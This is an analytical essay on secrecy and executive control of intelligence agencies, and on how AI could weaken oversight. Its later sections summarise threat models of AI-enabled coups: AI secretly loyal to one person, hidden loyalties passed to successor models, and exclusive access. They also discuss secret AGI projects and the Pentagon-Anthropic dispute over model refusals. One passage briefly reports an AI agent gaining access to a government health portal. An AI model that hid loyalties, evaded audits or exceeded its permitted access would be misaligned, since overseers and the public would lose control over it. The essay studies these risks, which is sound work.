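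Bob raises this problem of membership in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, a largely admiring review of the book Glennon made from his article. He asks where Truman belongs, or President Eisenhower, a general who warned the country about the power of the military and its suppliers. Senior Bush officials seem to belong to both camps. They pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support the invasion of Iraq, Bob writes, which looks like elected leaders bending an agency to their purpose. Official inquiries in 2004 and 2005 found no analyst who had changed a judgement on Iraqi weapons because of political pressure, though critics replied that pressure can work without an explicit demand.

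The theory is also hard to refute. Glennon expects presidents, Congress and the courts to win sometimes, because a few victories keep up the appearance that they are in charge. He doesn't say how many victories would disprove the theory. If Obama's order ending harsh interrogation only helped keep up that appearance, the same could be said of almost any other defeat for the managers. The theory is more useful as a description of incentives than as a claim about who controls policy.

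Glennon thinks there is little chance of restoring accountability without better-informed and more engaged voters. According to Bob, Glennon is deeply pessimistic about getting them and accepts that it is rational for a citizen with one vote to learn little about foreign policy. Secrecy is another obstacle, since even an attentive voter could hardly have opposed the bulk collection of phone records before Snowden's leak.

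### The "deep state" purge as a test

Since January 2025 Trump has tried to bring the permanent government under his control. He had blamed a "deep state" of disloyal officials for obstructing his first term. This idea overlaps with Glennon's thesis, but it implies a hidden conspiracy, which Glennon denies.

Lewis's *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* describes how Trump sought control of the civil service. His administration relied on the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president all executive power and that many legal limits on dismissing officials are therefore invalid. Trump removed officials whom the law allowed him to dismiss only for cause. He also revived Schedule F, a category that strips job protection from staff in posts that influence policy. The administration estimated that it could cover 50,000 positions. About 200,000 federal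 workers left in the first eight months. The 2004 revolt over Stellar Wind had depended on lawyers willing to dispute the president's reading of the law. Trump replaced such lawyers with others willing to find arguments for his reading.

Intelligence staff already had weaker job protection. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut her office's staff by about 40% in 2025. CIA director John Ratcliffe pledged to cut more than 1,000 positions over several years. Gabbard's office also revoked the clearances of current and former intelligence officials, which disrupted cooperation among the agencies.

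The dismissals included at least two analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a Venezuelan gang. Trump had used that claim to justify deporting alleged members of the gang without ordinary hearings.

Representative Jim Himes, the House Intelligence Committee's incoming chairman, told Reuters that analysts now hesitate to write on controversial subjects. He had read an official survey in which staff reported political pressure in 2025. Himes is a political opponent of the president and the survey is not public, so outsiders can't judge how common self-censorship is. But analysts who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over a finding have reason to be careful.

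Self-censorship also harms the leader who causes it. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign government controls a gang, and his analysts judge such questions correctly 80% of the time. If they report honestly, a report that it does should raise his confidence to 80%. If half of the analysts who disagree self-censor and report that it does, his confidence should rise only to 60%. If all of them do, the report should not change his confidence. He may not know how many are self-censoring.

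These events count against the claim that presidential control is nominal. In Glennon's account, career officials can always outlast elected ones, but in 2025 many lost their jobs or clearances within months, and the Republican Congress did little to examine these removals. Bureaucratic caution seems to have protected managers mainly while presidents chose not to dismiss them.

Changing the staff is easier than changing the programmes. Trump urged Congress to "KILL FISA" in April 2024, while he was running for president. By November 2026 his new intelligence director was asking Congress to renew Section 702 quickly. That reversal is consistent with Glennon's account, but also with a president finding the programme useful once it worked for him.

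### A CIA officer's complaint

The best-known recent claim that an agency resisted its elected leaders comes from inside the CIA. In April 2025 Gabbard created the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force to carry out Trump's orders on subjects including the origins of COVID-19 and the assassination of President Kennedy. James Erdman, a senior CIA operations officer, led its work on COVID-19. On 13 May 2026 he testified to a Senate committee under subpoena.

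Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent Erdman's written statement to Ratcliffe the next day and warned him not to retaliate. In the statement, Erdman accused the CIA of withholding documents from the task force and from Gabbard. He said the agency had illegally monitored the task force's phones and computers and its contact with whistleblowers, and had fired a contractor who had met investigators one day earlier. He also alleged that managers had overruled and retaliated against analysts who thought the virus probably came from a laboratory.

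The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater", according to Mediaite's *CIA Condemns Rand Paul for Subpoenaing Agent*. It objected that the committee had subpoenaed its officer without notifying the agency, and said it had already judged a laboratory leak the most likely origin. The quoted statement does not answer the allegation of monitoring.

That allegation matters most for the question of control, but the testimony alone can't settle it. Agencies lawfully monitor classified networks for spies and leakers, so whether the CIA acted legally depends on whose system it watched, who approved the monitoring and whether it singled out the investigators. An inspector general should be able to establish this from network logs and written approvals. Erdman was close to the events, but he was also defending his own investigation. Some of his other claims are doubtful. For example, he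 praised doctors for "curing COVID-19" with cheap existing treatments, but large trials of the most heavily promoted drugs found no such effect.

The two sides also disagree about files. Erdman testified that the CIA took back 40 boxes on the Kennedy assassination and MK-Ultra, its Cold War mind-control experiments. The Blaze (2026), in an excerpt from a book hostile to the agency, reports what the CIA told two Republican members of Congress who visited its headquarters. An archivist said the agency had taken nothing back, and that about 300 boxes had gone to Gabbard's team while 42 had been at another site for processing. She or her colleagues reportedly added that Gabbard's office would never see 11 other boxes because they revealed intelligence methods. If so, the CIA was refusing files to the official who by law heads the intelligence community. The visitors had to leave their phones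 and notepads behind, so only the participants' memories can confirm the account.

Ratcliffe, who ran the CIA throughout, is Trump's appointee, so it is too simple to treat this as a clash between career staff and elected leaders. If he approved the monitoring, two of the president's appointees were fighting over secrets. If he did not know about it, the episode would be strong evidence for Glennon's argument. The CIA moved towards the administration's view on the origin of the virus almost at once. According to Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials* (2026), the agency publicly favoured a laboratory leak in January 2025, after years without taking a position.

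Reactions followed party lines. Moffit (2026) complained in *How CIA Management Failed During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that no Democratic senator attended the hearing. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on IC's Analytic Integrity Failures Around COVID-19 Origins* (2026), Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, accused the agencies of deliberately misleading the country. Republicans mostly pursued the claim that officials had defied the president, while Democrats prepared to investigate whether his appointees had intimidated officials. Both could be true, since an agency may hide files from one appointee while its analysts fear another.

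Six months after the hearing, the administration was defending secrecy. Reason had reported in May that Gabbard's office was declassifying about 2,000 documents on the origins of COVID. By November, her former office was claiming that it could release no more, and a retired CIA officer was arguing that the reports would still be readable with redactions, according to Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026). Kamb works for a group that campaigns for disclosure.

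### Whom secrecy serves

Agency managers can use secrecy to hide a programme from the president, and a president can use it to hide one from everyone else. In the 1970s Senator Frank Church likened the CIA to a "rogue elephant", but a House inquiry found it "utterly responsive" to the president. The two cases look much the same to outsiders, because the agency will not explain itself in either.

The balance depends partly on who can dismiss whom. A manager who is hard to fire can delay an order until the next election, while one who can lose his clearance overnight will probably comply. It also depends on who controls information. The White House decided which lawyers could learn about Stellar Wind, which gave it control over the legal advice. Officials knew how many troops were in Syria, but the president did not.

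Control also depends on how much the president can attend to. If an administration settles 1,000 questions about secret programmes in a year and the president examines 50 of them, he could win every argument he joins and still leave 95% of the decisions to other people. Glennon would conclude that managers were in control, while an official who had just lost an argument with the president would conclude the opposite. Managers are therefore likely to prevail in long-running technical programmes that presidents seldom review, and presidents are likely to prevail in the operations and disclosures they care about.

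A president has broad power to declassify that no manager can match, so he can publish records that embarrass his rivals and keep the rest secret. Gabbard's task force had orders to release records on COVID-19, the assassinations, the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, and alleged domestic surveillance under Biden. Meanwhile, the government missed its deadline to publish the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on government searches.

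Managers and presidents often have the same interests, and then neither has much reason to expose the other. The CIA's interrogation programme suited both for years. An overseer with independent access to files and a secure job would help whether a manager was deceiving the president or the president was using the agency for himself.

Job protection for officials is a harder question. Making everyone easy to dismiss weakens managers who hide things from the president, but also analysts and lawyers who tell him he is wrong. A government could protect people who report facts or interpret the law and leave those who run programmes easier to remove, but some officials do both kinds of work. An agency's general counsel advises on what the law allows and also helps managers get their plans approved, so a president who wanted a more obliging lawyer could always claim to be replacing a manager.

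## How AI changes the position of those who hold the secrets

Presidents and agency managers need staff to run a secret programme and explain it to lawyers and legislators. AI systems now do part of that work, and often nobody can fully explain why a system gave a particular answer. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls hard-to-interpret AI used inside secret agencies a "double black box". Her 2025 book of that name examines the consequences for the people who are supposed to check those agencies.

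### The double black box

Most current AI systems learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An engineer can inspect the numbers a system has learned but usually can't say which of them made it flag a particular traveller as a suspect. Outside researchers can partly compensate by testing a public system on many cases, but they can't test a classified one.

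Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, reports that Deeks expects them to struggle to trace the data that went into an AI system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did without a human, or whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also have little interest in investigating, since both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

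Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and they usually defer to the executive on national security, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), a report on a lecture by Deeks. Officials can already avoid explaining a decision by saying that their reasons are classified, and Deeks expects that they will also be able to say that nobody knows how the AI reached its conclusion. An inspector general reviewing the decision may find a score with no reasons attached.

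When an AI system is opaque, every reviewer is less likely to notice a violation, so adding people to the access list helps less than it did in the earlier calculation. But people are hard to interpret too. An analyst may act on a hunch he cannot put into words, or give a false reason. An auditor cannot question a machine under oath as she can an analyst, but she can run it a thousand times on slightly different cases to see what changes its answer. In that respect the AI system is easier to examine, provided that the agency lets her use it.

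Deeks wants Congress to pass a law modelled partly on the rules for covert action, requiring reports to legislators and presidential approval for high-risk uses of AI. Faiza Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, supports more reporting but doubts that the model fits. A covert action is a separate event that a president can approve and report, but an AI system that helps direct a battlefield may run around the clock. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs to hear about, and Patel asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate them.

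If such a system makes 10,000 recommendations a day and 0.1% of them break the law, it makes 3,650 illegal recommendations a year. Congressional staff who examine 100 of the year's recommendations at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding an illegal one. They could ask the agency to report just the serious violations, but then the agency would decide what counts as serious.

Patel was also sceptical of Deeks's call for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, since the result could be boilerplate. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Deeks cited as an example of openness, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate". Deeks suggested that technology companies might sometimes restrain the government. Patel thought this unlikely, because the companies were pressing agencies to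 adopt AI and warning against regulation. Rules from October 2024 made agencies list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel preferred to build on these by publishing unclassified summaries of the lists. President Trump replaced those rules in June 2026, according to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026), so her proposal would now need a new legal basis.

AI systems already in use give Deeks's argument some support. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them, including an Israeli military system, Chinese and Russian surveillance platforms, and facial recognition vans in Britain. They concluded that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military bodies, often escape formal oversight. When systems were split among many users, each party could pass responsibility to another.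 The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to study, so their sample leaves out the most secret systems and can't show how common either problem is.

### Fewer people who can refuse, complain or leak

Opacity makes AI harder to judge, but AI's effect on staffing may matter more. Secret programmes have needed many people, and each of them could refuse an order, complain to an inspector or tell a reporter. Most did none of these things, but the few who did were enough to constrain or expose secret activity. John Ashcroft refused to sign Stellar Wind's renewal, a CIA officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Thomas Tamm told a reporter about a programme he had never had access to.

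A sufficiently capable AI could translate intercepted calls, write the software, choose the targets and draft the reports. Suppose that it lets a programme shrink from 500 people to 20, and that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, as in the earlier example. The chance of a leak then falls from 39% to 2% over one year, and from 99% to 18% over ten years. In David Grimes's model, too, a leak is less likely when fewer people know the secret. The true fall could be larger, because managers would probably keep the 20 people they trusted most.

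Replacing employees with AI could make refusals of illegal orders rarer, even if the AI is able to refuse. If each of 500 employees independently has a 1% chance of refusing an illegal order, there is a 99% chance that at least one will refuse. But 500 copies of one AI system share the same training. If there is a 1% chance that the training produced a system that refuses such orders, there is only about a 1% chance of any refusal. Real copies would vary more, because each would see different instructions. And a system that did refuse might stop the whole programme at once, which a single employee can rarely do.

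Secret programmes are known to have depended on many people. The prediction that AI will replace most of them is an extrapolation, and no publicly known secret programme has yet worked that way. For now, AI may instead bring more people into contact with secret work, since agencies buy it from companies whose staff have their own views. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, the military used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. An Anthropic employee then asked an executive at Palantir, the contractor whose software the military used to access Claude, what part the model had played. Pentagon leaders reportedly took offence at the question.

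### Three ways a small group could gain control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes the staffing argument to its extreme. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and the paper argues that this dependence spreads power through a society. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and identifies three risk factors that could let a few people seize a state.

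| Risk factor | What it would allow | What existed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to office-holders | Replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order | AI that helps with analysis and planning in agencies still staffed by people |
| Hidden loyalties | Deploying AI that passes security tests while secretly serving one person | Laboratory demonstrations of models that conceal a goal |
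| Exclusive access | Using AI for hacking, weapons or strategy that nobody else can match | Publicly announced limits on who can use some abilities |

AI systems could become loyal to office-holders without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival quickly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. Forethought does not expect this by default because it thinks the public and officials will press for AI that follows the law, but leaders have obvious reasons to push for AI that obeys them.

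If most of an AI company's staff were obedient AI systems, the head of the company could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Goertzel worried about a similar secret override and hoped that fear of rivals would deter its builders. That deterrent is weaker here, because only the person at the top would have anything to fear. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors would need access to the model, its training data and the code used to train it. In a classified project, the people holding the secrets would decide which auditors got that access, just as President Bush decided whether ethics investigators could look into Stellar Wind's lawyers.

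Exclusive access increases the other two risks, because the same system could advise a leader on how to get loyal AI into the army or help hide an AI's loyalty from auditors. Even if AI always did what its designers intended, all three risks would remain, because the designers might intend it to obey one person.

Forethought acknowledges that all three factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, when the paper appeared, and that the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. A secret agency could slide into abuse with much less than a coup requires. A president with a loyal surveillance system could watch journalists for years while elections continued, and no engineer would be there to have doubts and tell someone.

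### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Exclusive access could begin with a company that doesn't announce its best system. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects this to happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this delay while using the system to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors, and anyone with the power to shut them down.

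As the AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know about it. A few dozen would have to determine whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo argues that the leaders of a secret AI project would tell the president about it even if their motives were bad. If they did not tell him and an employee raised the alarm, he might be shocked and close the project. But if they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would probably see the same employee as a traitor. He could then help to tighten security and discredit the complaint. He would lack the expertise to judge the project's safety himself, and he would hesitate to consult many outsiders because each one might leak.

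Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that its makers wrongly believe to be trustworthy, partly because they would want to believe they had not taken huge risks. His probabilities are only guesses. The five kinds of failure he defines add up to 45%, and all his figures together add up to 95%. If the AI were trustworthy, the same small group would hold enormous power over everyone else. He imagines that they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they had made and ask the AI how to avoid it. Nobody in that story sets out to seize power, so it illustrates the slide better than a coup would.

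He used to think that openness was dangerous because it would set off a race that the most careless or aggressive developer would win, and he hoped that responsible people would get to AGI first. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He adds that China's government would find out anyway, and compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the first atomic bombs secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (A few congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944, when it needed more money, but ordinary members voted the funds without knowing their purpose.) He would let the public know what the latest systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping secret the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

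The comparison with Soviet spying works less well for smaller rivals. A foreign intelligence service may discover a breakthrough whatever the company publishes, but other companies probably spy less effectively, and a published result could show them which methods to invest in. Kokotajlo accepts that openness has costs and says he isn't confident in his conclusions. Stellar Wind shows that officials do keep out experts who might object or leak, but the rest of Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a handful of people hold a system that outthinks everyone else, is a forecast.

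### What an AI could do for overseers

AI could also make secret work easier to check. An AI system can log every instruction it receives and every file it opens, whereas the CIA kept few formal records at its main secret prison. Overseers could use AI themselves. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation drew on more than six million pages, which would take one person about 100 working years to read at two minutes a page. An AI system could search them all in a small fraction of that time and point staff to the pages that contradicted what the agency had told Congress.

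Designers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this, along with several independent suppliers for military AI. It believes such measures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them begins early enough. It also advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other dangers.

Advocates of a guarded national project are more optimistic about centralisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that private companies could not protect the most advanced AI from foreign spies. He trusted the military chain of command and constitutional checks more than the heads of a few companies. On this view, a government can guard a facility closely and still admit inspectors with clearances. The obvious precedent is the American nuclear weapons programme.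 A joint committee of Congress with access to atomic secrets oversaw it from 1946 to 1977, although critics thought the committee grew too close to the officials it supervised.

All these benefits depend on who controls the system. Whoever runs it can switch off the log. The FBI's search filter for Section 702 data kept no record of its use for about a decade. An overseer's AI can search only the files the agency hands over, and the CIA removed documents that Senate staff could previously read.

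An AI trained to refuse illegal orders would also have to know what the law is. In late 2001, the government relied on a secret Justice Department opinion by John Yoo to justify Stellar Wind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. An AI that treated the opinion as authoritative would have run the program as readily as the NSA's staff did. An AI that rejected the opinion would have been right about its flaws, but it would also have overruled the Justice Department, and officials may not want to buy an AI that can do that.

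### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how officials respond when a supplier limits what its AI will do. BGR reported that Claude was the only AI authorised to handle classified information when the dispute came to a head. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) describes a memo of 9 January in which the Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI for any legal purpose, regardless of a company's policies. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

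The Pentagon said it had no interest in either forbidden use, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. A source close to Anthropic said the company wasn't accusing the Pentagon of planning either use. The argument was over who would decide on such uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, drew the same conclusion from emails between Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of Pentagon research, made public in one of the lawsuits. The source close to Anthropic also warned that AI could combine legally obtained data into profiles of the whole population, which no law explicitly forbids.

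"All lawful purposes" is a weak limit when the government can keep its reading of the law secret, as it did with the bulk collection of phone records until 2013.

On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred its products from Pentagon contracts under two separate laws. In August a California court struck down one of the bans as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority cited two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026): Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break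 its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought that the law required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

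The government had a serious argument that a model that stops working in combat could get soldiers killed, and that nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy. But the ruling means that a model's refusals, which Forethought counts as a safeguard, can help justify excluding it. The case is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that refused something plainly illegal, since the questions at the unnamed agency may have been harmless and Anthropic later fixed the problem.

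Patel's doubts about companies as a check look partly right. One company resisted and lost its Pentagon business. But a senior official had told the news site Axios in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual restrictions for Pentagon work, and that one of the three had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard.

The government then turned its position into a general rule. On 5 June Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current policy on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarises its main requirements:

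- AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate under law and policy.
- Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system the government uses.
- Agencies must, where the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.
- Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for keeping up with privacy rules.

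A commander can stop a controllable system when it malfunctions, but such a system also does what the commander wants, so requiring controllability could make lawful refusal look like a defect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, credits the memorandum with treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. But he points out that it leaves open who decides what is lawful, and he wants Congress to write the limits into law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

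### Other evidence from 2026

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. This is a mild form of exclusive access, and it is well justified because the same abilities would help criminals. It is also a shallow secret, because OpenAI told the public what it was withholding.

Companies can be slow to tell a government about something it doesn't know to ask about. OpenAI took from June to September 2026 to tell Australia that one of the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Some American surveillance programmes stayed hidden for decades, but even this shorter delay left Australian officials unable to judge the incident or respond to it in the meantime.

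On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The force coordinates policy, deals with companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, and has 120 days to produce a report. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's announcement in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In an interview quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton had rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries would carry on.

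Clayton now coordinates national AI policy while heading the intelligence community, whose reports Congress relies on. These roles would put him close to the centre of any future classified project. But Trump announced the force publicly, and its published tasks don't include building or running an AI system, so the appointment isn't evidence that a secret guardian exists.

A smaller episode is more relevant to the staffing argument. In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about his use of AI chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited press reports that he had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, about a month before American forces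 did so. The letter also raised the possibility, without establishing it, that faulty AI advice had contributed to an American strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school.

A president who puts such a question to an intelligence analyst creates a witness, who may disagree, write a memo or testify later. If he asks a chatbot, there may be no witness, and the only trace is the saved conversation. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers these records, and they asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps them. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI exchanges that they rely on for decisions, but each agency judges when an exchange is important enough to keep. From January, Raskin and Garcia's party will control the House and can subpoena the conversations, but it can obtain only those that somebody saved.

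## Which parts of a protective superintelligence would need to be secret

A government that built a protective superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) could publish some facts about it and keep others secret. It could decide separately whether to disclose the system's existence, its mandate, the rules it acts on, its general abilities, its detection methods, its current targets, the dangerous knowledge it holds, its weights and keys, and its logs. Some of these would help an attacker far more than others. The government would probably want to classify the whole project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, because it would have many enemies to hide it from.

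### Keeping only the key secret

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on the enemy's ignorance of how it works. Cryptographers now state his principle more broadly, that a system should stay secure when everyone knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that many soldiers have to know how a cipher machine works, so one captured machine or one traitor can give away the design. Replacing the design may take years, but an army can change a key overnight.

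Publishing a design also lets outsiders find its mistakes. In 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but keep a spare key for the authorities. The NSA had designed the cipher and classified it. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device built on the same design and found that users could make the spare key useless and still encrypt their messages. When the government wanted a new standard cipher a few years later, it published 15 candidates and invited cryptographers to break them. The NSA has since approved the winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard, for Top Secret information.

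An agency can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by designing a system to survive exposure and still say nothing about it. The principle fits some of a guardian's secrets better than others. The guardian's operators could replace a stolen password in minutes, but they couldn't take back weights that a spy had copied. Training a replacement might cost billions, and the thief would still have the old system.

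### Who gains from disclosure

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) argued that each is right in different conditions. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them to fix it or alerting more of them. In Swire's model, information that mostly helps defenders should be published, and information that mostly helps attackers, such as the route of a troop ship, should be kept secret. Information that helps both a great deal should be shared with a limited group, and secrecy hardly matters for information that helps neither.

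Swire had outside attackers in mind. With a guardian, the public also needs defending against the secret-holders, so disclosure that exposes misuse counts as help to the defenders. Sorted that way, the parts look roughly like this:

| Part | What attackers would gain | What defenders and the public would gain | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A warning to be careful | Deterrence, and something to ask about | Publish |
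| Mandate | Very little | A standard to judge it by | Publish |
| Rules of action | Little, if its choices are random | Predictable limits | Publish the rules, hide each choice |
| General abilities | Proof of what is possible | A basis for deciding whether to keep it | Publish broad test results |
| Detection methods | Anything from nothing to a way past them | Outside testing | Decide method by method |
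| Current targets | A chance to escape | Little until the case ends | Hide, then disclose |
| Dangerous knowledge | Possibly a weapon | Better defences, in expert hands | Share with a few specialists |
| Weights and keys | A copy, or control | Almost nothing | Hide |
| Logs | Clues to targets and methods | Evidence of misuse | Show overseers now and the public later |

The mandate is the easiest part to make public, because a terrorist learns nothing useful from a law that tells the guardian to prevent engineered pandemics. The one difficulty is that a very detailed mandate might name a danger few people had thought of. A government could put such details in a classified annex, but the annex would become secret law unless the published mandate limited its contents, for example by restricting it to weapons able to kill more than a million people.

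Officials also hide things for reasons other than security. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy for competitive advantage. A guardian's managers would have competitors, such as agencies that wanted their budget and politicians who wanted to close the project. Hiding a bad test result might help the managers against these competitors without preventing any attacks.

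### A deterrent nobody has heard of

A threat can change someone's behaviour only if they know about it. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to fire Soviet nuclear missiles after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet government did not announce it, and the American public learned of it only in the 1990s. Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who had never heard of it. One explanation is that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less need to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain.

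A secret guardian would have one advantage, since plotters who don't know about it take fewer precautions. Suppose that 100 people would try to cause a catastrophe if they expected to succeed, and that a secret guardian would stop 95 of them and miss five. If the guardian were public and 90 people gave up, ten would still try. Even if those ten learned enough from the publicity to cut the guardian's success rate to 80%, two would get through. Secrecy would be the better choice only if the success rate fell below 50%.

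The result changes if most attackers don't care about being caught. If only 20 of the 100 gave up, the other 80 would still try, and a public guardian would have to stop almost 94% of them to match the secret one. Announcing the guardian would then help only if it barely reduced the guardian's skill at stopping attacks. The case for announcing a guardian is therefore strong when the likely attackers are governments or criminals, who have something to lose, and much weaker when they are people willing to die.

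Publicity about a guardian's existence need not include its methods, though. People know that tax inspectors exist without knowing which returns they will check.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

A guardian with limited resources would have to choose what to watch, and it might seem that publishing how it chooses would be disastrous. Game theory suggests otherwise. Suppose that one guard can protect site A, worth 2, or site B, worth 1, and that an attacker strikes one of them each night. An attack on a guarded site fails. The guard's losses are:

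| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at B | 2 | 0 |

If she is at A with probability *p*, her expected loss is 2(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and *p* from an attack on B. An attacker who knows *p* will choose the site with the larger loss. She does best by making the two losses equal, which gives *p* = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2/3. Publishing this rule doesn't help the attacker, because the expected loss is the same at both sites.

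But if he also learns where she is each night, he always strikes the other site. He gets 1 on the two-thirds of nights when she is at A and 2 on the rest, so her expected loss doubles to 4/3. Staying at A every night would limit her loss to 1. Randomising is better than that only if he learns her choice less than half the time. The valuable secret is therefore her location on the current night, and it no longer matters by morning.

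The guard could try hiding the rule as well. If she were sure the attacker expected her to toss a coin, she would know he would strike A, and she could wait there and lose nothing. But if he watched for a few weeks and noticed she never left A, he would switch to B. Hiding the rule helps only while the attacker guesses it wrong, and the guard may not know when he corrects his guess.

In this game, publishing the rule neither helps nor hurts, because whatever one side loses the other gains. Publishing can help when some outcomes are bad for both sides. Suppose a guardian decides each day whether to inspect a laboratory that might break safety rules. The guardian loses 1 for each inspection, which prevents the harm from any violation, and 10 for each violation it misses. The laboratory gains 1 from an unnoticed violation and loses 9 if caught, so it will comply if the chance of inspection is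 above 10%. A guardian that announces an 11% rate and keeps to it loses an average of 0.11 a day. If the guardian can't make a believable promise, it is tempted to skip inspections when it expects compliance, which in turn tempts the laboratory to cheat. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the laboratory cheats 10% of the time and the guardian loses an average of 1 a day, about nine times as much.

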